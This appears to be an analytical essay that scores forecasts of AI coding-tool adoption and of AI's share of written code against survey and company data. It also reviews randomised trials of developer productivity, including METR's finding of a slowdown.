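Gartner forecast that 50% of enterprise software engineers would use AI coding tools by 2027, then raised the forecast to 75% by 2028, and finally to 90% by the same year. Those dates have not arrived, but surveys through late 2026 are already enough to judge the forecasts in part. The forecasts can be read broadly, to count every professional developer who regularly uses AI, or narrowly, to count only engineers at large companies who use a licensed coding tool.

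| Forecast | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| 50% by 2027 | Passed by 2025 | Probably passed, but nobody has published a direct count |
| 75% by 2028 | Passed by January 2026 | Open, likely to come true |
| 90% by 2028 | Too close to call, with over a year left | Open |

### Any regular use by professional developers

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 68% of professional developers used AI at least weekly, well above 50%. JetBrains put regular use of AI tools for development at 85% in 2025, according to Digital Applied (2026), and at 90% in January 2026. The January figure would also meet the 75% forecast, even if AI users were three times as likely as non-users to answer the survey.

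The 90% forecast has no such margin. In mid-2026, JetBrains found that 90% of its sample used agents weekly, so at least 90% of them regularly used some assistant. But SlashData's figure for early 2026 was 88%, and SecurityLab reported 83% from Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, which includes people who don't program for a living. If AI users were only 20% more likely than non-users to respond to JetBrains' survey, its 90% would mean a true rate of 88%. Still, the earliest deadline is 1 January 2028, and a small further rise would put the rate clearly above 90%.

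### Licensed tools in large companies

Gartner's documents support the narrow reading. *Magic Quadrant for AI Code Assistants* (Walsh and Khandabattu, 2025), Gartner's comparison of the products on sale, lists features such as administrator controls and a guarantee that the vendor won't train its base models on customers' code. It includes only vendors with at least 100 paying organisations. Gartner's *Set Up Now for AI to Augment Software Development* recommends GitHub Copilot and similar products to almost any enterprise, but warns that many will find the trade-offs of "nonenterprise" services such as ChatGPT unacceptable. An engineer who pastes code into a free chatbot may therefore not be a user in Gartner's sense, although the surveys behind the broad reading count her.

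The closest survey figure is JetBrains' 74% for use of specialised developer tools in January 2026, but it covers employers of every size. About 30% of the people who gave an employer size in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey worked at organisations with 1,000 or more employees. If that share was the same among JetBrains' respondents, use at large companies could have been below 50% only if use elsewhere was above 84%. Small companies use AI more, but a gap of 34 points is hard to believe, so the 50% forecast has probably come true even on the narrow reading.

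By the same arithmetic, the 74% figure doesn't show whether the 75% forecast has been met, because use of 60% at large companies and 80% elsewhere would also average 74%. Some of the developers counted in the 74% pay for their own tools or use free versions, so the licensed share could be even lower.

Surveys of managers don't close the gap. BCG's *State of GenAI across SDLC* (2025) surveyed about 500 technology chiefs at organisations with more than 50 engineers in November 2025. Of their companies, 62% had bought and deployed GitHub Copilot, and another 20% had evaluated it and might buy it. But BCG excluded companies with no plans to adopt generative AI, which raises these percentages, and only about 35% of the companies surveyed had annual revenue above $1 billion. The percentages are also shares of companies, not of engineers.

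LeadDev's *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?* (2026) reports higher figures from a survey of nearly 600 people. Claude Code led with 78% adoption, and 50% named it as the tool in most active use. The shares for the three leading tools add up to 82%, as one would expect if each respondent named only one. The article describes the second figure as a fall in daily use, which "drops to 50%", but someone whose company used Copilot most could also have used Claude Code every day. An executive quoted in the article says that a company may not consistently pay for a tool it has "adopted", so even the 78% doesn't measure licences.

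Revenue is an even poorer guide to developer numbers. Gartner's *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum* puts spending at $9.8 billion to $11.0 billion a year as of April 2026. At $10 a month, the price GitHub first charged individuals, the lower figure would buy about 82 million subscriptions, three times the 26.9 million software engineers in the Stanford exercise. *Analyst Firm Positions on AI in Software Engineering (2025-2026)*, a compilation, gives Gartner's estimate for 2025 as $3.0 billion to $3.5 billion. Spending therefore roughly tripled, while the share of developers using AI, already 79% in 2025, could have grown by at most about a quarter. Most of the increase must have come from heavier use, higher prices or a wider definition of the market. Vendors are also moving from a fee per user to charges based on use, so a company can give every engineer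 access and pay only for those who use it.

A researcher could collect the missing number cheaply by asking a random sample of large employers how many software engineers they have, how many have access to a coding tool that the company pays for, and how many of those used it last week. Adding up vendors' counts could count the same developer more than once, because the companies in BCG's survey had an average of 2.8 coding tools each. A partial answer may already be available. Our World in Data calculates its chart from the individual answers that Stack Overflow publishes, and anyone could filter those answers by size of employer, if the published file includes it. That would limit the count to developers at large employers, but it wouldn't show who holds the licence.

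Gartner (2026) expects AI coding to cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028. That would give employers a strong reason to ration it, which could reduce the number of developers using it before then. But employers would probably limit the heaviest users before taking the tools away from anyone, and such limits would not make a forecast of how many people use the tools wrong.

### The S-shaped curve of adoption

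A new tool usually spreads slowly while few people have it, quickly once it is familiar, and slowly again when only reluctant people are left, so a chart of the share who use it is S-shaped. In the simplest such curve, the logistic curve, growth at any moment is proportional to the product of the share who use the tool, p, and the share who don't, 1 − p. If the constant of proportionality, or speed, is 0.77 a year, use grows by 0.77 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 19 percentage points a year, when 50% of people use the tool, and by 0.77 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about seven points a year, when 90% do.

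That makes percentage points a bad way to compare speeds. The usual remedy is a formula called the logit, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

The fraction inside the brackets is the odds, the number of users for every non-user. It is 1 when half of developers use the tool, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. On a logistic curve the odds multiply by the same factor every year, so their logarithm rises in a straight line whose slope is the speed of adoption. At 0% the odds are 0, which has no logarithm, so the 0% that Our World in Data once used as its 2020 starting point can't lie on such a line.

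Gartner's second forecast was for a rise from 10% at the start of 2023 to 75% at the start of 2028. The logit of the share would go from −2.20 to 1.10, a rise of 3.30 in five years, or 0.66 a year. At that rate, by mid-2026, three and a half years in, it would have reached −2.20 + 3.5 × 0.66 = 0.11, or a share of 53%. The table gives the same calculation for all three forecasts and for Stack Overflow's surveys, treating Gartner's baselines as exact.

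| Path | Start | End | Rise in logit per year | Share in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, first forecast | 5%, November 2023 | 50%, start of 2027 | 0.95 | 38% |
| Gartner, second forecast | 10%, early 2023 | 75%, start of 2028 | 0.66 | 53% |
| Gartner, third forecast | 14%, early 2024 | 90%, start of 2028 | 1.00 | 67% |
| Stack Overflow, all respondents | 44%, 2023 | 78.5%, 2025 | 0.77 | 89%, if the trend continued |

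If "by 2028" means the end of that year, the second and third forecasts require rates of only 0.55 and 0.80 a year, and their paths reach 43% and 55% in mid-2026. With either deadline, both paths are far below the 83% to 96% reported in the 2026 surveys.

### Was the speed right and the starting level wrong?

Stack Overflow's figures of 44%, 62% and 78.5% have logits of −0.24, 0.49 and 1.30, so use rose by 0.73 logits in the first year and 0.81 in the second. SlashData's figure rose from 76% to 88% between early 2025 and early 2026, an increase of 0.84 logits. These yearly increases are all between those in Gartner's second forecast (0.66) and third forecast (1.00).

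The starting levels are much further apart. Under the second forecast, Gartner's 10% would have grown to about 12% by May 2023, when Stack Overflow found 44%. At the rate of growth in Stack Overflow's surveys, getting from 12% to 44% takes more than two years. Gartner may have judged the speed of adoption about right but started from too low a level.

The forecasts were "roughly right" only in a loose sense, because the speeds they required are uncertain. Gartner gave its baselines only as upper limits ("less than 10%"), so each speed in the table is the slowest that would meet the forecast's deadline. If the true share in early 2023 was 4%, the second forecast required a speed of 0.86 a year. If the share in early 2024 was 8%, the third required 1.16, about 1.5 times the speed Stack Overflow recorded.

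The speed of adoption also varies between groups. Stack Overflow found that use among people learning to code rose from 63.0% in 2024 to 73.3% in 2025, a rise of 0.48 in the logit, compared with 0.81 for all respondents. Engineers at large companies could also adopt at a different speed, since they often have to wait for approval from a security team.

The most serious objection is that Gartner's low starting levels may have been correct for licensed tools. The trade site CIO Dive's report on the second forecast described the baseline as developers who said they had "deployed" AI coding tools, which sounds more like a company rollout than a person trying a chatbot. In an emailed reply to an enquiry, Gartner wrote that 18% of organisations had deployed AI code assistants, 25% were deploying them and 20% were running pilots. These add up to the 63% it published with the second forecast, so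 they probably come from the same survey in late 2023. If the organisations were all the same size, and 20% of engineers had the tool where deployment was complete, 4% where it was under way and almost none elsewhere, the overall share would be 0.18 × 20% + 0.25 × 4% = 4.6%, just under the 5% ceiling that Gartner gave that November.

If the baselines were right, however, Gartner may have got the speed wrong. Going from 14% in early 2024 to JetBrains' 74% for specialised tools in January 2026 takes a rise of 1.43 a year in log-odds, much faster than the 1.00 in the third forecast. If the rate at large companies was 60%, the rise was 1.11 a year, close to the forecast. The explanation that Gartner got the speed right and the starting point wrong therefore holds only on the broad reading. On the narrow reading, Gartner may have underestimated the speed or made no large mistake.

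The logistic curve is also only an approximation. Stack Overflow's curve, extended backwards at 0.77 a year, reaches 10% in late 2020, months before GitHub released the first preview of Copilot. Use must have grown faster before the 2023 survey than after it, most likely because ChatGPT, which needed no installation, came out between the preview and the survey. Three surveys also don't prove that growth follows a curve rather than a straight line. A straight line through the first two results gives 80% for 2025, as close to the actual 78.5% as the logistic curve's 77%. But the same line gives 98% for 2026 and an impossible 116% for 2027.

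### What the forecasts told a reader at the time

A useful forecast tells people something they couldn't easily have worked out from published figures. On the broad reading, Gartner's first forecast, published in November 2023, falls far short of that standard. It predicted 50% by 2027, but Stack Overflow's survey had already found 44% in May 2023, and the following year's survey found 62%. A straight line between those two results crosses 50% in about September 2023, so among Stack Overflow's respondents the forecast had probably come true before Gartner published it.

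In the same announcement, Gartner said that AI coding assistants would reach mainstream adoption in two to five years, or between November 2025 and November 2028. It didn't define "mainstream". If use by half of developers is enough, the assistants reached it about two years before the earliest of those dates.

When the second forecast came out in April 2024, only one Stack Overflow survey was available, so it wasn't yet possible to calculate how fast adoption was growing. But in that survey, 70% of respondents were already using AI tools or planning to soon, close to the 75% that Gartner expected by 2028. IT Brew's *Majority of devs will use AI tools by 2028, survey finds* (2024) described majority use as a future development, but Stack Overflow's survey that year found that 62% of respondents were already using the tools.

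The third forecast can be compared with a stronger benchmark than the earlier ones, an extrapolation from the two surveys available by July 2025. Continuing the rise from 44% to 62% on the logistic curve gives 77% for 2025, 88% for 2026 and 90% by about autumn 2026. The path implied by Gartner's third forecast was at 42% in mid-2025, when Stack Overflow found 78.5%. For 2026, the extrapolated 88% matches SlashData's figure and is slightly below JetBrains', but it is five points above the 83% from Stack Overflow's own survey, whose question had changed. The extrapolation was therefore much more accurate than Gartner's forecast, at least on the broad reading.

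On the narrow reading, there was no public data series to extrapolate, so Gartner's forecasts could have given software buyers new information. A manager deciding on licences in 2024 might reasonably have wanted to know that an analyst firm expected three-quarters of enterprise engineers to have them within four years, but she had no way to check later whether the forecast was right.

### Gartner's later statements and its forecasts for agents

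Gartner raised its 2028 forecast from 75% to 90% without explaining the change in the announcement, and its public statements in 2026 focus on newer products. Its description of a conference session, *Magic Quadrant Power Session* (2026), comes closest to assessing the forecast, calling the use of AI "now ubiquitous in software engineering". That is consistent with a share of 90%, but the description gives no number and could include any kind of AI. An update of the "less than 14% in early 2024" figure, using the same definition, would be far more useful.

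Such an update has become less likely because Gartner has replaced the category. Virtualization Review's *AI Firms Push Cloud Giants from Leaders Quadrant* (2026) reports that the annual comparison of "AI code assistants" became one of "enterprise AI coding agents", with a new definition built around autonomous and semi-autonomous tools. Anyone scoring the old forecasts in 2028 will have to decide whether engineers who use only agents count as using code assistants. They should count, because agents took over the assistants' work and leaving these engineers out would make adoption appear to fall as the tools improved.

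In one of the new forecasts, quoted in GitHub's *Gartner Magic Quadrant for Enterprise AI Coding Agents* (2026), Gartner predicts that more than 70% of enterprise software engineers will rely on coding agents by 2028, for both synchronous and asynchronous tasks. Synchronous presumably means working alongside the agent, and asynchronous means leaving it to run and coming back later. Gartner (2026) also expects over 65% of engineering teams using agentic coding to treat code editors as optional by 2027. This figure covers only teams that use agentic coding, so it isn't an adoption rate, and the forecast could come true even if only one team in ten used agents.

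The 70% forecast looks cautious beside the rise in agent use among Stack Overflow respondents, from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026. That is an increase in the logit of about 1.16 in roughly a year, much faster than AI tools in general had spread, and at that rate the share would have reached 70% by autumn 2026. But the main survey in summer 2026 implies that about 55% of all respondents used agents, if Stack Overflow's 66% for coding agents is a share of AI users. An engineer who works with an agent in her editor all day but never leaves one to run alone also wouldn't count towards the forecast, so a survey would need to ask about both habits to test it.

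## How much code AI writes, and how those forecasts fared

Gartner forecast how many people would use AI, while Dario Amodei, Thomas Dohmke and Kevin Scott forecast what share of code it would write. None of the three specified a unit for measuring that share. Depending on the unit, a company could truthfully report 30%, 60% or 90% for the same week's work.

### One week of code, counted four ways

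Suppose the online shop's developers spend a week adding gift vouchers. By Friday they have merged 20 commits containing 1,000 new lines, all the same length. They typed 400 of the lines themselves, accepted 300 from code completion and had an agent write the other 300. The agent is listed as co-author on 18 of the 20 commits, including some where it added only a test.

The maker of the completion tool counts the characters that developers accepted from it and reports an AI share of 30%. The head of engineering counts lines from any AI tool and gets 60%. A researcher who can see only the repository counts commits with an AI co-author and gets 90%.

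Another method is to count functions. If the new code contains 40 functions and AI wrote 24 of them, the result is again 60%. But a function with 15 lines from AI and 10 typed by hand has to be counted as either AI-written or human-written. If all 40 functions were mixed like that, and each was credited to whoever wrote most of its lines, AI's share would be 100%, although it wrote only 60% of the lines.

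The counts are also affected differently by deleted code, human edits and boilerplate (necessary code that takes little thought, such as settings). Each of the last three columns shows the same week with one change.

| What the team counts | As merged | Developers accept 200 more lines from completion, then delete them | The team leaves out 200 lines of the agent's boilerplate | A developer edits 100 of the agent's lines |
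|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters accepted from completion | 30% | 42% | 38% | 30% |
| Lines from any AI tool | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Functions written by AI | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Commits with an AI co-author | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first count includes suggestions the developer later deleted if the editor records each one when the developer presses Tab and never checks whether it was kept. The line count falls after the edits if the team credits each line to whoever changed it last. A single command to rename a voucher field might change 100 lines, which would lower AI's share by ten points. The function count leaves out the boilerplate here because it is in settings files, which contain no functions.

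Deleting old code hardly shows up in these measures. If an agent deletes 5,000 obsolete lines, the counts of new lines and functions don't change, and the count of co-authored commits rises by one. If the developers have switched off the agent's signature, that count doesn't change either.

### Detecting AI's code in public projects

Most repositories don't record whether a person or AI wrote each function, so Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions from the code itself. They needed examples whose authors they knew. For human code, they used Python functions from 2018, before capable code-writing models existed, and added some human-written functions from 2022 and 2024 because programming style changes over time.

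To get examples of AI-written code, the researchers had one language model describe each human-written function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. The two functions in each pair did the same job, so the classifier had to learn how AI writes code and couldn't rely on what AI tends to write code for. They used two models because a single model that had seen the original might have copied it too closely.

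On functions it hadn't seen before, the classifier scored 0.964, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Given one AI-written function and one human-written function at random, it would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI's work about 96% of the time. This is different from labeling 96% of functions correctly, and the estimate of AI's share depends on how often the classifier mistakes human code for AI code and AI code for human code.

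If a hypothetical detector flags 30% of all functions as AI-written, the true share depends on the detector's error rates. If it catches 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, the true share is (30 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 29%. If it wrongly flags 10% of human ones instead, the true share is 25%. If it wrongly flags 5% but catches only 70% of AI-written functions, perhaps because developers have edited them, the true share is 38%. Errors like these can shift an estimate by several points, but they are too small to make a true share of 90% look like 30%.

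*Who is using AI to code?*, published in *Science* in 2026, covers more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. It estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States at the end of 2024, before the first preview of Claude Code. That is slightly below the 30.1% in the 2025 preprint. The abstract uses "currently" for the 29% estimate, which readers could easily take to mean 2026.

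Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, an announcement from the institute that led the study, puts AI's share of new American code at about 5% in 2022. By the end of the study, it puts the share at 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. According to the preprint, the team analysed all American users but sampled 2,000 users per quarter in each of the other countries. The estimated American share jumps after the releases of Copilot's preview, ChatGPT and GPT-4. These jumps are good evidence that the classifier was detecting AI, because a gradual change in how people write Python wouldn't produce jumps at those times.

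Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, according to the institute. The study, which inferred gender from first names, found no difference in AI use between women and men.

The researchers also compared each developer's output at different levels of AI use. They estimate that AI raised quarterly output, measured in code contributions, by 3.6%, compared with an estimate of 2.4% in the preprint. Experienced developers accounted for the gain, and early-career developers showed no significant benefit. The institute applied the 3.6% to the wages that US employers pay for programming, and valued the increase at $23 billion to $38 billion a year. As a check, the team looked at the years before AI coding tools, when any AI code the classifier detected had to be a false alarm. Those false alarms didn't predict output. Even so, the researchers caution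 in the preprint that the study's design isn't ideal for establishing cause. A developer may, for example, use AI more because a new project requires more code.

The study's biggest limit is that it covers only Python in open-source projects. According to the preprint, many Chinese developers use a different site, Gitee, which could distort the Chinese figure. The classifier was also trained only on code written wholly by a person or wholly by a model, but much real code is a mixture. The preprint's stated target is code written with "substantial AI assistance", so the 29% covers more than code AI wrote alone. Later models may write in ways that a classifier trained on older ones would miss, so repeating the study today would require retraining it.

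### What developers report about their own code

The best figure for 2026 comes from a survey of developers. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) uses the company's May to July survey, in which respondents estimated how they had produced their code for work in the previous month. The average estimates were 47% fully generated by agents, 38% written by themselves with some AI assistance, and 27% written without AI.

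Those averages add up to 112%. JetBrains explains that people chose ranges, such as 1% to 20%, and that it used the midpoint of each range. A developer whose real split was 45%, 45% and 10% would therefore count as 50.5%, 50.5% and 10.5%, a total of about 112%. Some people may also have estimated badly, although JetBrains discarded answers that added up to far from 100%. Scaling the three averages to total 100% gives 42%, 34% and 24%.

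The 47% is also an average across developers, so it can differ from AI's share of all code. JetBrains sorted its respondents into three groups by how they write code.

| Group | Share of developers | Average share of code fully generated by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic coders | 31% | 84% |
| AI-assisted coders | 47% | 40% |
| Manual coders | 23% | 10% |

If agentic coders each produced twice as much code as other developers, agents' share of all code would be about 55%. Even if agentic coders produced all the code, that share would be around 84%.

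Few developers have AI write all their code. About 22% said agents generated more than 80% of theirs. The figure was 32% among people whose main tool was Claude Code and 42% among Codex users.

JetBrains's findings seem to differ from the GitHub study's in two ways. JetBrains found that senior developers were more likely than juniors to leave nearly all their code to agents, while juniors were more likely to write code with AI's help. In China, Japan and South Korea, 32% to 35% of developers got more than 80% of their code from agents, about twice the share in Europe. China may have overtaken Europe after 2024. Johannes Wachs, one of the GitHub study's researchers, thought Chinese models such as DeepSeek might help it catch up. The GitHub study may also have missed Chinese developers who were already using AI elsewhere.

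The GitHub study covered only Python, but that may matter less than it seems. In JetBrains' survey, developers who mainly used Python or Java got 48% to 51% of their code from agents, close to the overall average. Those who mainly used Go, JavaScript or TypeScript averaged 54% to 55%. C and C++ developers wrote the largest share of their code by hand, at 38%.

In a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they committed or contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). JetBrains' rescaled figure for code fully generated by agents is also 42%, but this doesn't mean AI's share stayed the same, because Sonar's figure includes code that people wrote with AI's help. Adding JetBrains' assisted code to its generated code gives 76%.

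### Google's figures, and a few from its rivals

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has given a series of figures for his company.

| Date | Share | What he said it measured |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Over 25% | New code that AI generated and engineers reviewed and accepted |
| June 2025 | About 30% | Code that uses AI-generated suggestions |
| Autumn 2025 | 50% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |
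| April 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |

Coverage of the first figure soon blurred the fact that it referred only to new code. McKenna (2024) specified new code in the article but not in its headline, *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*, and ITPro's *Google CEO says more than 25% of the company's code is now* applied the figure to Google's "internal source code". AI's share of all code can be much smaller than its share of new code. If a company with 100 million lines adds ten million in a year and AI generates a quarter of those, AI has written about 2% of the company's code.

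Pichai was vague about the 30% figure. On Lex Fridman's podcast, according to a transcript on Amplenote, he said that about 30% of code used "AI-generated suggestions or whatever it is". Code that uses a suggestion may be mostly written by humans. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, nevertheless treats this 30% and the later 75% as part of one trend. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) leaves out the 30% and goes from 25% to 50% to 75%, which is safer. In the April statement, which IT Brief UK quotes, Pichai described the 75% as "AI-generated and approved by engineers", so code that engineers rejected presumably doesn't count.

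The uneven growth in Google's figures is a reason for caution. On the logit scale, the AI-written share of Google's code rose by only 0.25 in the eight months to June 2025, then by 0.85 in the roughly four months to the autumn. Agents improved quickly that year and may explain most of the jump. Google may also have started counting code from agents alongside accepted completions, which would account for part of the rise. It is unclear from any of these statements whether the percentage refers to characters, lines or changes.

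Google's latest figure is still 75%. In October 2026 Pichai said that the share of code written by AI was no longer relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*). He has a point, since a percentage near its ceiling can't show much further progress. But this shift also means that the longest company series may stop just before it reaches the levels Amodei and Scott forecast.

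By mid-2025, Microsoft had claimed a share similar to Google's, as Daniotti and colleagues noted when they compared both companies' figures with their own figure of 30%. Semafor reported that Meta was aiming for levels similar to Google's 75% by the middle of 2026. But Meta's target was for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they committed. If all engineers produced equal amounts of code and the other 35% used no AI, Meta could meet that target with AI involved in only about 49% of its code.

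Anthropic's statements are harder to put in a series. In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, a range so wide that his own forecast could have either come true or narrowly missed. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's first figure and then Amodei's range, which it calls an "even higher" share. That comparison is valid only if Amodei was also counting new code that engineers had accepted, which his remark doesn't establish.

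### Did AI write 90% of code by September 2025?

Amodei's deadline was 10 September 2025 at the latest. If he meant all professional software, the forecast was clearly wrong. AI wrote about 29% of American developers' open-source Python functions at the end of 2024, and the share at Google, which makes its own AI models, was 50% in the autumn of 2025. JetBrains' figure was still only 47% in mid-2026.

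Reporters at The Information put the question to Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, that September for their column *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*. Claude gave the forecast an F, estimating that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, though this one agrees with better sources. Rahul Sonwalkar, founder of the startup Julius AI, told the column he wouldn't have been surprised if AI was writing or drafting 90% of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users see, but he thought the share was much lower for the systems behind it. Amodei's forecast could therefore have seemed about right to a developer who builds web pages.

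Amodei's forecast is more likely to have been right if he meant only Anthropic's own code. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether AI was now writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly".

Redwood Research examined that claim a little over seven months after the original forecast. It concluded that a minority of teams had reached about 90% of merged lines but that the company's average was "more like 50%". For example, if a third of equally productive teams were at 90% and the rest at 30%, the average would be 50%. Redwood's estimate draws partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check it, and it conflicts with one employee's public claim that the company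 had reached 90%. Still, Amodei's qualification supports Redwood's conclusion that the average was below 90%, because few teams could be far behind if the average were that high.

Redwood thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, counting everything useful that AI wrote, including scripts that someone ran once. By that measure, the forecast was nearly right, and possibly exactly right. But few people who heard "90 percent of the code" would have thought of throwaway scripts, and Amodei didn't mention them.

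Amodei also defended the forecast by saying that people thought it had failed because Anthropic hadn't dismissed 90% of its engineers. Dismissals would be a bad test, since he had said from the start that programmers would still specify and design the software. But this defense doesn't answer Redwood's objection, which is about lines of code.

| Whose code | 90% by September 2025 | 90% by March 2026 | 90% by December 2026 |
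|---|---|---|---|
| All professional developers | No | No | Almost certainly not |
| Anthropic, merged code | No, about 50% in October | Uncertain | Probably |
| Anthropic, all useful code | Close, perhaps yes | Probably | Probably |

The later verdicts for Anthropic are projections. Redwood expected AI's share of merged code to reach 90% nine to 15 months after the forecast, between December 2025 and June 2026, with March 2026 as the midpoint. Google's record suggests a slower path. Google took about six months to go from 50% to 75%, and at the same speed on the logit scale Anthropic would have reached 75% in April 2026 and 90% in October. Anthropic's engineers had good reason to move faster than Google's, since they were building and testing Claude Code. On either path, Anthropic has probably reached 90% by now, three to nine months late on Redwood's estimate and a little over a year late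 on the slower path.

Even the longer delay would be a moderate error for a forecast about one company. Redwood read Amodei's "three to six months" as giving the event about a 65% chance within six months, which leaves about a 35% chance of a miss. The post's author had predicted that it wouldn't happen. He estimated that if both had given a full set of probabilities, he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, meaning he would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did.

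Amodei's second forecast was that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all" code. Across the whole profession, that plainly hadn't happened by 10 March 2026. In JetBrains' survey a few months later, developers still wrote about a quarter of their code without AI. But because Amodei said only "may", the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong. Within Anthropic, even the faster projection has AI's share reaching 90% somewhere around that date, and going from 90% to 99% is a larger step on the logit scale than going from 50% to 90%.

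### Dohmke, Krishna and Scott

Dohmke's 2022 forecast runs until October 2027. If it meant that Copilot would write 80% of everyone's code, it has almost no chance of coming true. Only 21% of professional developers used Copilot at work in mid-2026, so even if it wrote all their code, that would be about a fifth of the total, assuming all developers produced the same amount. If it meant 80% of the code in files where Copilot is switched on, it could still come true, and the 46% that GitHub reported in 2023 was a good start. If it meant that developers would accept 80% of Copilot's suggestions, it looks too high, since engineers at 1mg, an Indian online pharmacy, accepted only 35% to 38% of generated code. The acceptance rate also matters less as agents replace inline suggestions.

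Dohmke's forecast was more accurate for AI in general than for his own product. Agents' share of all code would have to rise by about 1.2 logits a year from JetBrains' figure of 47% to reach 80% by October 2027. That is possible, since Google's share rose faster between autumn 2025 and April 2026, but the share at most companies will probably rise more slowly than at Google.

Arvind Krishna's forecast that AI would write 20% to 30% of code was too low if he meant it as a ceiling. Google passed it within about seven months, and JetBrains' average was well above it by mid-2026. Since he gave no date, it is fairest to say he underestimated how soon the share would grow.

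Scott's forecast of 95% by 2030 is on course. Agents' share was 47% in mid-2026 and would have to rise by 0.9 logits a year to reach 95% by the beginning of 2030, or by 0.7 to reach it by the end. AI's share of American Python functions rose by roughly 0.85 logits a year between 2022 and the end of 2024. The last few points could be the hardest, because 95% leaves hardly any room for holdouts. If one developer in 20 still got only 10% of her code from agents in 2030, the other 19 would have to average 99.5%.

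## Whether the tools save developers time

Developers may not finish work any earlier even if an agent writes most of their code, because they also have to instruct it, wait for it and check the result. Comparing tasks done with AI to tasks done without it won't show whether AI saves time, because developers choose which tasks to use it for.

Suppose an online shop has two developers, and AI has no effect on how fast either one works. The fast developer takes two hours per task and uses AI on eight tasks out of ten. The slow one takes four hours and uses AI on two out of ten. If both do the same number of tasks, the tasks with AI take 2.4 hours on average and the others take 3.6. The shop's manager would conclude that AI cuts the time by a third, but the averages differ only because the fast developer uses AI more.

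Developers also use AI for the tasks that suit it. If a developer gives an agent the short, repetitive jobs and does the difficult ones herself, the agent's work will look faster than hers partly because its jobs were easier. Comparing each developer with herself over time, as the GitHub study of Python code did, doesn't remove this problem.

A randomised trial deals with both problems by assigning AI use at random, for example with a coin toss for each task. Fast people and easy tasks should then appear about equally often with and without AI, so a large enough difference in time is good evidence of AI's effect.

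### Two early results

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, found that developers given GitHub Copilot finished a small programming task in 55.8% less time than those without it. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the developers came from the freelance marketplace Upwork and all wrote a simple web server in JavaScript. The 95% interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from 21% to 89%, so the trial was good evidence that Copilot helped with this task but not of how much it helped.

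Li and colleagues call the result a 55.8% increase in productivity, which understates it. A developer who needs 55.8% less time per task can finish 2.26 times as many tasks in a day, an increase of 126%.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied developers in their ordinary jobs rather than on a set exercise. Their trials covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks. If they worked the same hours as before, that is about 21% less time per task. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the gain was concentrated among junior developers, with little or no measurable gain for senior developers who knew their code base. Li and colleagues also cite figures from Cui's team showing that weekly pull requests rose by 13% to 22% at Microsoft but by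 7.5% to 9% at Accenture.

Both results are about early assistants, and neither can be assumed to hold for an experienced developer working with an agent in 2026.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, got the opposite result in a trial it ran between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, designed the trial to avoid weaknesses they saw in the earlier work. A basic web server is unlike most software work, and AI models have probably seen many similar programs in training. Cui's team counted pull requests, but a developer can split the same work into more of them.

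The researchers recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues that needed work, most of them small enough to finish in a couple of hours, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for that issue. Because the work was defined in advance, AI couldn't improve the result just by producing more code or pull requests.

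When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid them $150 an hour. They recorded their screens and reported how long each issue took, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

The developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The issues with AI took 34% longer on average, but the developers' own estimates suggest that those issues happened to be slightly harder. After adjusting for those estimates, Becker and colleagues estimated that AI increased completion time by 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. This is good evidence that AI slowed this group down, but the slowdown may have been tiny.

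A company that measured output in lines of code would have recorded a gain instead of a slowdown. Relative to the estimated size of the job, developers wrote 47% more lines when AI was allowed. If they took 19% more time, they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour.

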